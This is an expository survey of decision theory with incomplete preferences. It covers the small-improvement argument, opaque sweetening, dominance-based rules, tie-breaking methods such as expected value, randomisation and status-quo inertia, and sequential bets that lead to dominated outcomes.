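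Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*, and they usually apply it to an agent's preferences. Suppose someone prefers neither x nor y. If they are indifferent between the two, any improvement to x, however small, should make them prefer x. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, gives two examples from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Four quarters are worth the same as a dollar bill, and an extra penny makes them worth more. But someone who finds tea no better or worse than coffee may still feel that way after adding a little sugar to the tea, even if the sugar improves it. That person has a preferential gap between tea and coffee.

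The test can also show that an agent has no gap in its preferences. An agent whose utility is the square root of money is indifferent between the gamble and a sure $50, but prefers a sure $51 to the gamble.

### What the small-improvement argument needs

Suppose an agent is indifferent between x and y, and let x+ be a slightly improved x. The agent prefers x+ to x, so they should also prefer x+ to y. If they don't, they aren't indifferent between x and y after all, and since they prefer neither, there must be a preferential gap between the two. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) identifies the part of transitivity this argument relies on. The argument is valid if and only if, among these three options, an agent who prefers one option to a second, and is indifferent between the second and a third, also prefers the first to the third.

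A version that makes x slightly worse requires the mirror image of this rule. A third version replaces x with a variant the agent likes equally well, and requires indifference to be transitive. Van Hees and colleagues imagine a music lover who is indifferent between two Bob Dylan concerts and prefers the second to a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but has no preference between the first and the opera. This version is less useful because nobody with fully transitive preferences could have this combination of attitudes. If the first concert is at least as good as the second, and the second is better than the opera, the first is also better than the opera.

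A weaker assumption, *Suzumura consistency*, is enough to show that there is a gap between at least two of the three options. It rules out cycles in which each option is at least as preferred as the next and at least one is strictly preferred to the next. An agent that is indifferent between 50 dollars and the gamble could still satisfy it by having a gap between 51 dollars and the gamble.

But this pattern of preferences doesn't prove that the preferences are incomplete. Someone who prefers 51 dollars to 50, and has no strict preference between either sum and the gamble, might be indifferent between the gamble and each sum. Those preferences would be complete. They would violate transitivity but contain no cycle of strict preferences, and 51 dollars would be a best option, since the person likes it at least as much as each of the others. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that the pattern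 doesn't rule out rational choice. They add that it may cause more trouble if the preferences are complete than if they are incomplete, because only the incomplete ones can be Suzumura consistent and so avoid one kind of money pump.

Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, objects that the small-improvement argument can't support incompleteness without an independent reason to give up completeness instead of transitivity. This objection matters for an agent's preferences, but not for the dominance order, which is transitive by definition. But someone who is indifferent between the gamble and every sum from 1 dollar to 199 violates transitivity on a large scale. That seems harder to defend than intransitivity that comes from failing to notice a grain of sugar, and incomplete preferences are the more natural explanation.

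Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, suggests another explanation, that "better than" is vague. Vagueness might explain the tea and coffee case, but it can't explain why dominance leaves the money options unranked, because dominance is exactly defined and neither option dominates the other.

### Gaps from risk and gaps between outcomes

Gaps can arise in two ways. In the money example, the agent ranks all the payoffs, and any gap comes from not having settled how much risk to take. Adopting a utility function closes the gap, and so does learning how the coin landed, because 50 dollars is better than 0 and worse than 200.

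Someone choosing between careers in law and poetry may be unable to rank them even if they know exactly how each would go. More information wouldn't help, and neither would a settled attitude to risk, because the choice need not involve any risk.

The difference matters when an agent has to choose between gambles whose outcomes are incomparable. An agent with only the first kind of gap can expect to have a preference once the uncertainty is gone, while an agent with the second kind may know in advance that it will never have one.

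### Opaque sweetening

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised the problem that philosophers now call *opaque sweetening*. It concerns the earlier pair of coin-toss gambles, in which small improvements don't close the gap between A and B:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | A | B |
| Sweetened gamble | B+ | A+ |

Dominance requires the agent to prefer the sweetened gamble, but *statewise maximality* permits the agent not to. Under this principle, if in every state an agent may fail to prefer one gamble's outcome to another's, the agent may also fail to prefer the first gamble to the second.

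Hare favours *prospectism*, which agrees with dominance here. On this view, an agent ought to choose an option if every completion of their preferences gives it the higher expected utility. Suppose a completion gives A and B the utilities a and b, and the sweetenings add r and s. The plain gamble then has an expected utility of (a + b)/2, and the sweetened one has (a + b + r + s)/2, which is higher whatever a and b are.

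The rival view, *deferentialism*, allows people to adopt the attitude they would have if they were better informed, according to a review of Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Schoenfield defends a view of this kind with the case of a donor who must deliver cash to one of two charities, a meals programme or an arts programme. Neither donation would do more good than the other, and a small extra benefit wouldn't change that. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would like a lift. Prospectism requires the donor to drive east. Schoenfield thinks driving west is also permissible, because the donor already knows that going east will not turn out better than going west.

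Schoenfield argues that expected value matters only because it helps people get what is actually valuable. On this view, a theory that requires a choice known to bring no improvement has an "expected-value fetish". It is like a doctor who recommends spinach over kale when the patient knows that neither is healthier. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a similar principle called Competitiveness. According to Schoenfield, they support it by appealing to judgements about cases and to its resemblance to a dominance principle.

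Hare argues for the sweetened option by counting reasons. The donor's only reason to go west is that doing so will help one of the two charities. The donor has the same reason to go east, plus the additional reason of giving the traveller a lift. Schoenfield replies that helping whichever charity is in the west is a reason to go west only, and that gaining one reason for an action can weaken the other reasons for it. Hare's argument seems to survive this reply, because helping whichever charity is in the east is an exactly matching reason to go east, and the lift gives no obvious cause to discount it.

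### Deferring to a better-informed self

In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Bader argues that agents should compare gambles by dominance even when some outcomes are incomparable. Francis and Gustafsson add that deferring to one's informed self is often a mistake.

Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent's informed self, who knows how the coin landed, will certainly prefer one result to the other, but before the toss the agent should be indifferent. Similarly, an informed self would always rather have bet on the winning side than not have bet, but at bad enough odds it is irrational to bet on either side. So a deferentialist needs to explain why agents may defer to their informed selves about a lack of preference in particular.

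One possible explanation is that choice is ultimately about getting outcomes one prefers, so a state in which the agent prefers neither outcome should count for nothing. However, this leads to a stronger principle. An agent would have to prefer a gamble that gives a preferred outcome in some state and a dispreferred outcome in none. Francis and Gustafsson show that the stronger principle produces a cycle. Take three equally likely states, and an agent who prefers A+ to A but has a gap between B and each of them:

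| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

The agent must prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because gamble 1 is better in state 1 and there are gaps in the other two states. Likewise, the agent must prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, because it is better in state 2, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, because it is better in state 3. Dominance avoids this cycle because all three gambles have the same prospect. Bader had tried a similar argument, but Francis and Gustafsson point out that the published example doesn't quite produce a cycle.

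The cycle doesn't refute statewise maximality directly, since that principle only permits a lack of preference. It removes one motive for accepting it.

A small change to the table also creates a problem for dominance. If we replace the A+ in gamble 2 with a slightly better outcome, A++, that still has a gap with B, gamble 2 dominates gamble 1. But gamble 2 gives a worse outcome in state 1, and the agent has no preference between the outcomes in the other states. Dominance therefore requires choosing a gamble that has a one-third chance of turning out worse than the alternative and no chance of turning out better. Francis and Gustafsson's earlier reply, which adds up pay and fulfilment separately across the states, still supports dominance here, but the verdict is harder to accept than in Hare's case.

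### An apple, an orange and some poison

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly that the agent must prefer the sweetened gamble. They assume transitivity and the *Sure-Thing Principle*, under which an agent comparing two gambles should ignore any states in which they have the same outcome. They call an agent *coin-flip indifferent* between two outcomes if the agent does not care which comes with heads and which with tails.

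Everyone should be coin-flip indifferent between an apple and poison, since the apple is better in every respect and each is equally likely either way. The same goes for an orange and poison. From these two judgements it follows that an agent must be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even with a gap between them. The argument again uses three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
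|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

1. Gambles 1 and 2 both give the orange in state 2. In the other states they only swap the apple and the poison, so the agent is indifferent between them.
2. Gambles 2 and 3 both give the apple in state 3 and otherwise swap the poison and the orange, so the agent is indifferent again.
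3. Gambles 3 and 4 both give the orange in state 1 and otherwise swap the poison and the apple, so the agent is indifferent here too.
4. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give poison in state 3, so the agent can ignore that state. What remains is a swap of the apple and the orange.

Let A be the apple and B the orange. The agent is indifferent between the plain gamble, which gives A on heads and B on tails, and the swapped gamble, which gives B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble, which gives B+ on heads and A+ on tails, is better than the swapped gamble however the coin lands, so by transitivity the agent must prefer it to the plain gamble.

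The starting judgements about poison are hard to deny without almost entirely giving up reasoning from probabilities. The Sure-Thing Principle is easier to challenge. Some people violate it because they give certainty extra weight, though Francis and Gustafsson think this is irrational. But an agent whose only preferences are those that dominance requires satisfies the principle, because an outcome shared by two options adds equally to their chances of reaching any given level and so never changes which of them dominates. Supporters of the dominance-only rule can therefore accept the argument.

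### Two coffee shops and the definition of dominance

Russell supports the objection to the usual definition of dominance with the example of Inga, who wants good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere in which to write. She has a gap between having only the one and having only the other. The Percolator always offers both, but is closed a third of the time, which would cost Inga most of her writing day. Quixote's is always open but less reliable:

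| Outcome | The Percolator | Quixote's |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Good coffee only | 0 | 1/3 |
| Relaxed atmosphere only | 0 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/3 | 0 |

By the usual definition, the Percolator dominates Quixote's. It has the better chance of providing both good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere. The two shops have the same chance, two thirds, of doing at least as well as good coffee alone, and the same chance of doing at least as well as a relaxed atmosphere alone. Both are certain to do at least as well as providing neither. But if losing the day is bad enough, Inga should clearly go to Quixote's.

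The usual definition does not compare the options' chances of yielding at least one of the two good things, because no single outcome marks that threshold. Russell's first repair uses sets of outcomes as thresholds. A set qualifies if, whenever it includes an outcome, it also includes every outcome at least as good. The set of all outcomes except "neither" qualifies. Quixote's is certain to yield an outcome in this set, but the Percolator has only a two-thirds chance of doing so, so the Percolator no longer dominates Quixote's.

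This repair works whenever the two prospects have finitely many outcomes, but it can fail when they have infinitely many. Suppose Lexy cares about love and money, and any extra love matters more to her than any amount of money. She will get a random amount of love, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and she can also pick up a 100-dollar bill. Since each exact amount of love has probability zero, taking the money doesn't change the probability of any of the qualifying sets. Under the repaired definition, leaving the money is therefore at least as good as taking it, which is plainly wrong.

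Russell finally defines dominance by matching outcomes. One prospect weakly dominates another if their outcomes can be paired, keeping each prospect's probabilities, so that the first's outcome is at least as good in every pair. Strict dominance also requires that the second doesn't weakly dominate the first. For payoffs in dollars, this agrees with the usual definition. The sweetened gamble still dominates the unsweetened one, since A+ pairs with A and B+ with B, so repairing the definition doesn't help statewise maximality.

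Inga's choice suggests a limit to counting considerations separately, as the reply about pay and fulfilment does. Each shop has a two-thirds chance of good coffee and a two-thirds chance of a relaxed atmosphere, so the separate totals are equal. But the shops differ in whether the coffee and the atmosphere are bad at the same time. Counting considerations separately works best when an outcome's value is the sum of the values of its parts.

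### Apples and oranges

In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) defends *Negative Dominance*, a weaker principle than statewise maximality. Under this principle, an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if the agent prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The principle has no bearing on opaque sweetening, because the agent prefers A+ to A and both are possible outcomes. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is compatible with dominance.

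Treating options as incomparable conflicts with expected-value reasoning. Suppose a consumer likes both apples and oranges but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. The consumer finds keeping their present fruit incomparable with giving up two oranges for four apples, and also with giving up two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between the two trades gains one apple and one orange on average, which seems to make it better than no trade. Yet the consumer will end up with one of the trades, and prefers neither to no trade.

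Lederman shows that Negative Dominance also conflicts with *Independence*, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Independence requires an agent's preference between two lotteries to stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Suppose the consumer is neutral about risks that involve only one kind of fruit.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as no change, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges. By Independence, a lottery with equal chances of all four results is also as good as no change.
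2. Now add four oranges to the result in which the consumer loses four apples, and four apples to the result in which the consumer loses four oranges. The lottery is now better than no change.
3. In two of the four results the consumer gains four oranges, and either loses four apples or keeps them all. Since the consumer is neutral about risk in apples, these two together are as good as gaining four oranges and losing two apples for certain. Likewise, the other two are as good as gaining four apples and losing two oranges.
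4. So an even chance of the two original trades is better than no change, which violates Negative Dominance.

Lederman takes this as a reason to explore theories without Independence, and proves that one such theory is consistent. An agent whose preferences extend no further than dominance doesn't accept the first step, because dominance doesn't rank an even chance of gaining or losing four apples against no change. This agent can satisfy both Independence and Negative Dominance, but has no view about many ordinary risks.

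Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance instead. They imagine a job offer with two options. The plain option is 160,000 dollars a year and 35 days of vacation. The mystery option is an even chance of 100,000 dollars with 55 days or 200,000 dollars with 5 days, which averages 150,000 dollars and 30 days and so is worse on both counts. Someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the plain option, even if they have a preferential gap between it and each of the two possible packages. They think that forbidding this preference, as Negative Dominance does, shows an "overall-ranking fetish", because it gives weight to overall preferences between outcomes beyond the considerations that produce them.

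The example is persuasive if the person's preferences have gaps because they haven't settled how much a day of vacation is worth. If a day is worth more than 3,000 dollars, the package with 55 days is better than the plain option. If it is worth less than about 1,333 dollars, the package with 5 days is better. Between those figures, the plain option is better than both. But whatever positive value a day has, the plain option is better than the average of the two packages, so the person can prefer it to the mystery option without deciding what a day is worth. The example is less persuasive for someone who, like Inga, cares about which good and bad features come together.

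### Two people and one coin

Negative Dominance can also be part of an argument against incomparable outcomes. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) consider the lives of an artist and a banker, and suppose that neither life is better than the other, even if one is slightly improved. In one lottery, a coin flip decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In a second lottery, both people become artists with slightly improved lives if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails.

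Each outcome of the second lottery seems incomparable with each outcome of the first, so the second lottery is not better according to Negative Dominance. But each person has an even chance of the two careers under either lottery, and the artist's life is slightly better under the second, so each person's prospect under the second lottery dominates their prospect under the first. *Personal Good* is the principle that one lottery is better overall than another if it gives some people a dominant prospect and leaves everyone else's prospect unchanged, provided everyone's chance of existing stays the same. The second lottery is therefore better according to this principle. If both principles are true, the two lives can't be incomparable. The argument also works if nonexistence replaces the banker's life, so it counts against views on which adding a person can make two populations incomparable.

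Tarsney and colleagues think people who believe in incomparability would most naturally give up Negative Dominance, especially if they take incomparability to mean that several complete rankings are equally acceptable, as in the job example. But statewise maximality entails Negative Dominance in this setting, so they would have to give up statewise maximality too, and with it Schoenfield's position.

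They could instead reject Personal Good, as some egalitarians already do because it ignores how equal people's lives turn out to be. Personal Good also leads to strange results when there is no limit on how many people might exist. Tarsney and colleagues describe two lotteries in which each possible person has the same chance of existing. Each person who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life under the first lottery, but only a one-third chance under the second. Yet total welfare is certain to be negative under the first and positive under the second.

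Personal Good also threatens the first kind of gap, which comes from risk. Suppose the payoffs are numbers of happy people who will exist, with more always better, and the choice is between 50 people for certain and an even chance of 0 or 200. If it makes no difference who the people are, we can treat the sure option as creating one group of 50 on heads and a different group of 50 on tails. Moving the second group from tails to heads still leaves everyone with a one-half chance of existing, so by Personal Good the new lottery is just as good as the old one. The new lottery creates 100 people on heads and none on tails. The gamble can be set up to create 200 on heads and none on tails, so it dominates the new lottery.

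Tarsney and colleagues use the same method to reduce a comparison between any two lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities to a comparison between two outcomes. If all outcomes are comparable, then so are all these lotteries. Their conclusion is about which lottery is better, not which choice is rational, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks that dominance alone ranks lotteries. If more happy people are always better, the method also ranks lotteries by the expected number of people, however small the chance of the prize. Anyone who values the dominance-only rule because it lets people decline long shots therefore has a reason to doubt Personal Good, or to deny that one group of people can simply replace another.

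## Three undominated options: rules for making the choice

An agent without a settled preference may still have to choose. Suppose the three options are 50 dollars for certain (the sure payment), an even chance of 10 or 120 dollars (the even gamble), and a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 dollars and otherwise nothing (the long shot).

| | Chance of at least 10 | At least 50 | At least 120 | At least 10,000 | Mean |
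|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Even gamble | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 65 |
| Long shot | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |

An option is undominated if it is more likely than every other to reach some payoff level. The sure payment is the most likely to pay at least 50 dollars, the even gamble is the most likely to pay at least 120, and only the long shot can pay 10,000. So all three are undominated. Second-order dominance doesn't rank any pair of them either, nor does almost dominance at the laboratory tolerance of 5.9 per cent.

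Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, calls an option *maximal* if the agent strictly prefers no other option to it, and *greatest* if it is at least as desirable as every other option. An agent with a complete and transitive ranking always has a greatest option on a finite menu. An agent that compares options by dominance alone has three maximal options here and no greatest one, so it needs some other way to choose.

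### Averages and worst cases

An agent who maximises expected value takes the long shot, and will go home with nothing 99 times in 100.

An agent who looks only at the worst payoff takes the sure payment, since 50 dollars is better than 10 or nothing. This rule ignores probabilities, so the same agent would choose the sure 50 dollars over a gamble that pays a million dollars with probability 0.999999 and 49 dollars otherwise. It also lets the agent take a dominated option when worst payoffs tie. For example, a sure 50 dollars and an even chance of 50 or 120 have the same worst payoff, although the second dominates. The agent therefore has to rule out dominated options before comparing worst payoffs.

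Rules like these disagree even more when the agent doesn't know the probabilities. Denœux gives the example of an investor who is choosing among five stocks and has no idea which of three economic scenarios will occur. One stock can be ruled out because another is never worse and sometimes better. Each of the remaining four is chosen by some well-known rule. The first stock has the highest worst payoff, and the third has the highest best payoff. The fourth has the highest average payoff across the scenarios, and also the highest midpoint between its best and worst payoffs. The second has the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best stock in the scenario that occurs.

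Denœux finds this disturbing and looks for axioms that would favour one rule. Minimising regret fails one of them, because adding a sixth stock that the investor won't choose can switch the choice from the second stock to the fourth. Arrow and Hurwicz showed that, under their axioms and some regularity assumptions, the choice can depend only on each option's best and worst payoffs. That may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities, but here it would mean ignoring that the long shot pays out only 1 per cent of the time.

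### Expected value as a tie-break

The agent could instead discard dominated options first, then choose whichever remaining option has the highest expected value. If the menu is finite and every option has a finite mean, this rule permits exactly the same choices as maximising expected value from the start, even though it looks like a modest supplement to dominance.

1. If X dominates Y, then X has a strictly higher mean. The difference between the means is E[X] − E[Y] = ∫ [Pr(X ≥ t) − Pr(Y ≥ t)] dt, taken over all payoff levels t. Dominance means that the bracket is never negative and is positive at some level. It must then also be positive over a short stretch just below that level, because neither probability jumps as t approaches a level from below. So the integral is positive.
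2. Nothing on the menu can therefore dominate an option with the highest mean, since a dominating option would have a higher mean still. Every option with the highest mean survives the first stage.
3. The highest mean among the survivors is then the highest mean on the whole menu, and the two rules select the same options.

The proof also works for any strictly increasing utility function with finite expectations, since a dominant option has the higher expected utility under every such function.

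The tie-break was meant to supplement the dominance-only rule, but on this menu it requires the long shot, which removes the freedom to decline long shots that draws some people to that rule. Discarding dominated options first makes a difference only when some means are infinite or undefined, as with Sempere's two games of ever-doubling prizes. Whenever means are finite, this procedure agrees with Sempere's own, which applies expected value first and keeps dominance as the backup.

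### One utility function, kept

The agent could also adopt a utility function and use it for every choice. If the function has constant relative risk aversion, the agent takes the long shot when the coefficient is below about 0.093, the even gamble when it is between 0.093 and 0.495, and the sure payment when it is above 0.495.

An agent who does this never takes a dominated option and treats later choices consistently. The drawback is that the function decides every close case, even though dominance gives no reason to adopt a coefficient of 0.4 rather than 0.6. With a coefficient of 0.4, the agent must take a sure 54 dollars over the even gamble, but must take the gamble over a sure 52.

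*Choices without preferences*, a paper in *Psychological Review*, makes this arbitrariness easier to accept. It divides the theory of rational choice into preference theory and "implementation theory", which covers how to choose when preferences are incomplete. An agent with incomplete preferences can be *coherently arbitrary*, settling an open question arbitrarily and then choosing consistently with the answer. For example, it can adopt a coefficient of 0.4 without believing that the even gamble is better than 52 dollars.

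A few known preferences can narrow the range of utility functions. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start with a class of possible models of someone's preferences, discard those that conflict with what the person has said, and rank one option above another only if all the remaining models agree. The result depends largely on which class the analyst chooses. Suppose the agent says it prefers the sure payment to the even gamble. If the class contains only functions with constant relative risk aversion, the coefficient must be above 0.495, so the sure payment is best. If it contains every increasing function, the statement eliminates only the even gamble, because utility could still rise steeply enough above 120 dollars to favour the long shot.

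### Picking at random

Rolling a die gives the agent each option with probability one third. The mean payoff is then about 72 dollars, with a 33 per cent chance of getting nothing. Some philosophers consider randomizing more than a last resort. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, argues that deciding with a random device has a psychological benefit that other arbitrary methods lack.

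Eric Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that whether randomising can harm an agent depends on why the agent has no preference. For an indifferent agent, randomising is no worse than deliberately selecting an option. But an agent with a preferential gap who randomises every time can end up with a sure loss after a series of choices, for instance by swapping 50 dollars for a gamble and then the gamble for 49 dollars. Deliberate selection can avoid such losses.

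It therefore helps to know whether an agent is indifferent between two options or finds them incomparable. Cailloux and Destercke mention a test that Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed in 2006. Under this test, two options are incomparable for an agent who would pay a small price to postpone the choice. An indifferent agent has no reason to pay unless it expects to learn something in the meantime.

### Keeping what one already has

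The best-known method of deliberate selection is to keep the status quo unless an alternative is better. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, calls this the *inertia assumption*. Bewley's agents don't know the probabilities of some events, so they consider a set of probability distributions and prefer one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. When neither option is preferred to the other, they keep the status quo.

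This explains why people who disagree rarely bet with each other. Suppose one person puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6, and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.8. At any odds, at least one of them considers a probability at which they would lose money on average, so they don't bet. They would bet only if the lowest probability one of them considers were above the highest the other considers.

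Bewley keeps standard expected utility theory for known probabilities, so Bewley's agents would have complete preferences over the three options here. But the inertia assumption can be combined with any incomplete preference, including one based only on dominance. An agent then keeps whichever option it already owns, whether that is the sure payment, the even gamble or the long shot.

If the agent starts with something else, the result depends on what that is. Someone who holds a 20-dollar note can exchange it only for the sure payment, because the other two options might pay less than 20. Someone who starts with nothing has a reason to take any of the three, since each dominates getting nothing, but inertia doesn't determine which. Mu's *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences* studies a procedure that does. The agent goes through the options in a list and switches only when the next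 one is better than the one it holds. On this menu it ends up with whichever option comes first. The order of the list is arbitrary, but the agent never ends up with a dominated option. If an option it passed over dominated its final choice, that option would also have dominated whatever the agent held at the time, and the agent would have switched.

Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption that a rational agent may satisfy, though it would be equally rational to move to an incomparable option. In favour of inertia, he points out that it protects an agent with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

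Mandler, an economist, defends keeping the status quo more strongly. Behavioural economists had often explained this behaviour by assuming that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, explains it with fixed but incomplete preferences. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that people can protect themselves from harm by keeping what they have until someone offers them something unambiguously better. On this account, people can rationally ask more for an item they own than they would pay to acquire it.

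The size of this difference depends on how incomplete the preferences are. An agent with only the preferences that dominance requires would pay at most 10 dollars for the even gamble but, once it owned the gamble, would refuse any sure sum below 120. It wouldn't pay a cent for the long shot, but if it already owned the long shot it would turn down a sure 9,999 dollars, because only the long shot can pay 10,000. Status-quo choice seems sensible only if the agent can compare most pairs of options. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler has in mind an agent like this, which will give up a unit of one good for enough of another but can't name an exact rate of exchange.

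### Anything undominated, and Levi's stricter test

The dominance-only rule permits all three options, so it doesn't help the agent choose among them. Background uncertainty can leave only one of them permitted. If the agent cares about total wealth, and the rest of that wealth follows a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation above about 15,000 dollars, the long shot dominates both of the other options. Many people are at least that uncertain about their lifetime earnings. The rule might then require them to take the long shot, the option they would be least inclined to choose. If their wealth has a floor, however, the long shot cannot dominate.

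The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, *E-admissibility*, for agents torn between several ways of evaluating their options. An option passes if at least one evaluation ranks it best or equal best. The looser test, *maximality*, requires only that no single alternative beats the option under every evaluation. If the evaluations are the expected utilities given by every strictly increasing utility function, the maximal options are the undominated ones.

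The sure payment, the even gamble and the long shot all pass Levi's test, because each is best for some coefficient of risk aversion. But an undominated option can fail it. One example is the gamble X from the discussion of screening, which is dominated by a coin toss between two alternatives but not by either alternative alone. With the payoffs relabeled 0, 1 and 2, X has probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the alternatives are a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2.

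Set the utility of 0 at 0 and the utility of 2 at 1, and let v, a number between 0 and 1, be the utility of 1. The expected utility of X is 0.5v + 0.2, the sure 1 has a utility of v, and the even chance has an expected utility of 0.5. X beats the sure 1 only if v is below 0.4, and it beats the even chance only if v is above 0.6. No value of v meets both conditions, so X never has the highest expected utility of the three.

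The coin toss between the two alternatives has an expected utility of 0.5v + 0.25, which is 0.05 higher than X's whatever v is. At least one of the alternatives must therefore beat X by 0.05 or more.

A graph shows why mixtures matter, with each option's chance of paying at least 1 on the horizontal axis and its chance of paying 2 on the vertical axis. The sure 1 is at (1, 0), the even chance is at (0.5, 0.5), and X is at (0.7, 0.2). Mixtures of the first two lie on the straight line between them, and X lies below this line. Expected utility is a weighted sum of the two coordinates with positive weights, so it is always higher somewhere on the line than at X. Since a weighted sum on a line is highest at one of the ends, either the sure 1 or the even chance always has higher expected utility than X. By the same reasoning, an option on any finite menu with finitely many payoffs passes Levi's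 test for strictly increasing utility functions if and only if no mixture of the options on the menu dominates it.

The two tests agree whenever the agent can randomise freely between its options, since any dominating mixture is then one of those options. The dispute still matters, even though almost anyone can toss a coin, because tossing one helps only if the agent abides by the result. Once the coin has selected the sure 1, the agent is again comparing it with X, and neither dominates.

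Without a coin, the case for Levi's test depends on accepting expected utility theory. No increasing utility function can justify taking X, which is a serious criticism if a rational agent should choose as if it had one. An agent that rejects the theory can rank X first and still respect dominance. For example, it might score each option by the smaller of two numbers: the chance of paying 2, and one half less than the chance of paying at least 1. X then scores 0.2 and both alternatives score 0.

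Levi's test also requires looking at the whole menu at once, because X passes when only one of the alternatives is available. An agent that keeps the status quo makes pairwise comparisons, so if it starts with X, it stays there. An agent that adopts an increasing utility function never takes X from this menu.

Random picking can go wrong even if every option passes Levi's test. Suppose X is replaced with an option that pays 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 0.24, 0.5 and 0.26. The new option is best when v is close to one half, so it passes. An agent that picks each of the three options with probability one third has a 0.753 chance of getting at least 1 and a 0.253 chance of getting 2. Taking the new option raises these chances to 0.76 and 0.26. Every agent that prefers more to less is therefore better off taking the new option than picking at random.

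### Complete rankings that ignore background risk

Adopting a complete ranking would be less arbitrary if some principle narrowed the choice. One possible principle is that adding the same independent risk to two options shouldn't change which one an agent prefers. For example, an agent who prefers the sure payment to the even gamble should still prefer it when that risk is added to both.

In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) work out which complete rankings of bounded gambles satisfy this principle. They assume that the ranking is transitive and continuous, respects dominance, and doesn't change when both options gain the same sum of money or the same independent risk with a mean of zero. They don't assume expected utility theory.

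Let Φ(X) be the sure sum that the agent ranks equal to X. If Y is an independent risk, X + Y must be as good as Φ(X) + Y, since background risk doesn't matter. This in turn must be as good as Φ(X) + Φ(Y), since adding a fixed sum doesn't matter either. So the value of two independent gambles together is the sum of their separate values. Mu and colleagues prove that every Φ with this property that also respects dominance is a weighted average of the quantities

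K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[e^(aX)],

for different values of a. Each K_a is the sure sum that an expected utility maximiser with constant absolute risk aversion of −a would rank equal to X. As a approaches 0, K_a approaches the mean. As a falls towards minus infinity, K_a approaches the worst payoff. Maximising expected value and going by the worst payoff are therefore both special cases.

This excludes many utility functions, including the square root of money, but it doesn't settle the choice among the three options. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion chooses the long shot if its coefficient is below about 0.000095 per dollar, the sure payment if it is above about 0.0104, and the even gamble if it is between those values.

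Some of the weighted averages also violate expected utility theory. Suppose an agent gives half the weight to the mean and half to the worst payoff. The sure payment and the long shot then both score 50, and the even gamble scores 37.5. A coin toss between the sure payment and the long shot has a mean of 75 and a worst payoff of 0, so it also scores 37.5. The agent ranks the sure payment and the long shot equally but prefers either one to the coin toss, which violates Independence.

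The choice among these averages is open only if thick-tailed risks are excluded. Pomatto and colleagues had already shown that only expected value remains if the ranking must cover every gamble whose moments are all finite, including many with fairly thick tails. This follows from their result that a suitable background risk makes the option with the higher mean dominate. A ranking that respects dominance must then put that option at least as high as the other when the background risk is present. If background risk makes no difference to the ranking, the ranking must also do so when the risk is absent. The other quantities K_a no longer qualify because each is infinite for some gambles in this larger set.

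An agent that wants to decline the long shot must therefore leave some options unranked, let background risk affect its choices, or consider only backgrounds with thin enough tails. The dominance-only rule leaves options unranked and lets background risk affect choices, since an added risk can rank options that were unranked before. Maximising expected value avoids all three, but only if every gamble has a mean. Mu and colleagues report that no measure of this kind exists, and even expected value fails, when the ranking has to cover all random variables, including Methuselah's Cauchy box.

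## Two bets offered in turn: judging whole plans or single choices

The rules for choosing among undominated options apply to one menu at a time. When choices come in sequence, an agent can follow the dominance-only rule at every step and still end up with a dominated result.

Suppose someone offers an agent two bets on a single toss of a fair coin. The first loses 10 dollars on heads and wins 15 on tails. The second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The agent must accept or refuse the first bet before deciding about the second, and the coin lands after both decisions. The agent knows all of this from the start.

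Each bet alone gives an even chance of losing 10 dollars or winning 15, which stochastic dominance doesn't rank against a sure 0. But an agent that takes both bets wins one and loses the other, so it gains 5 dollars for certain.

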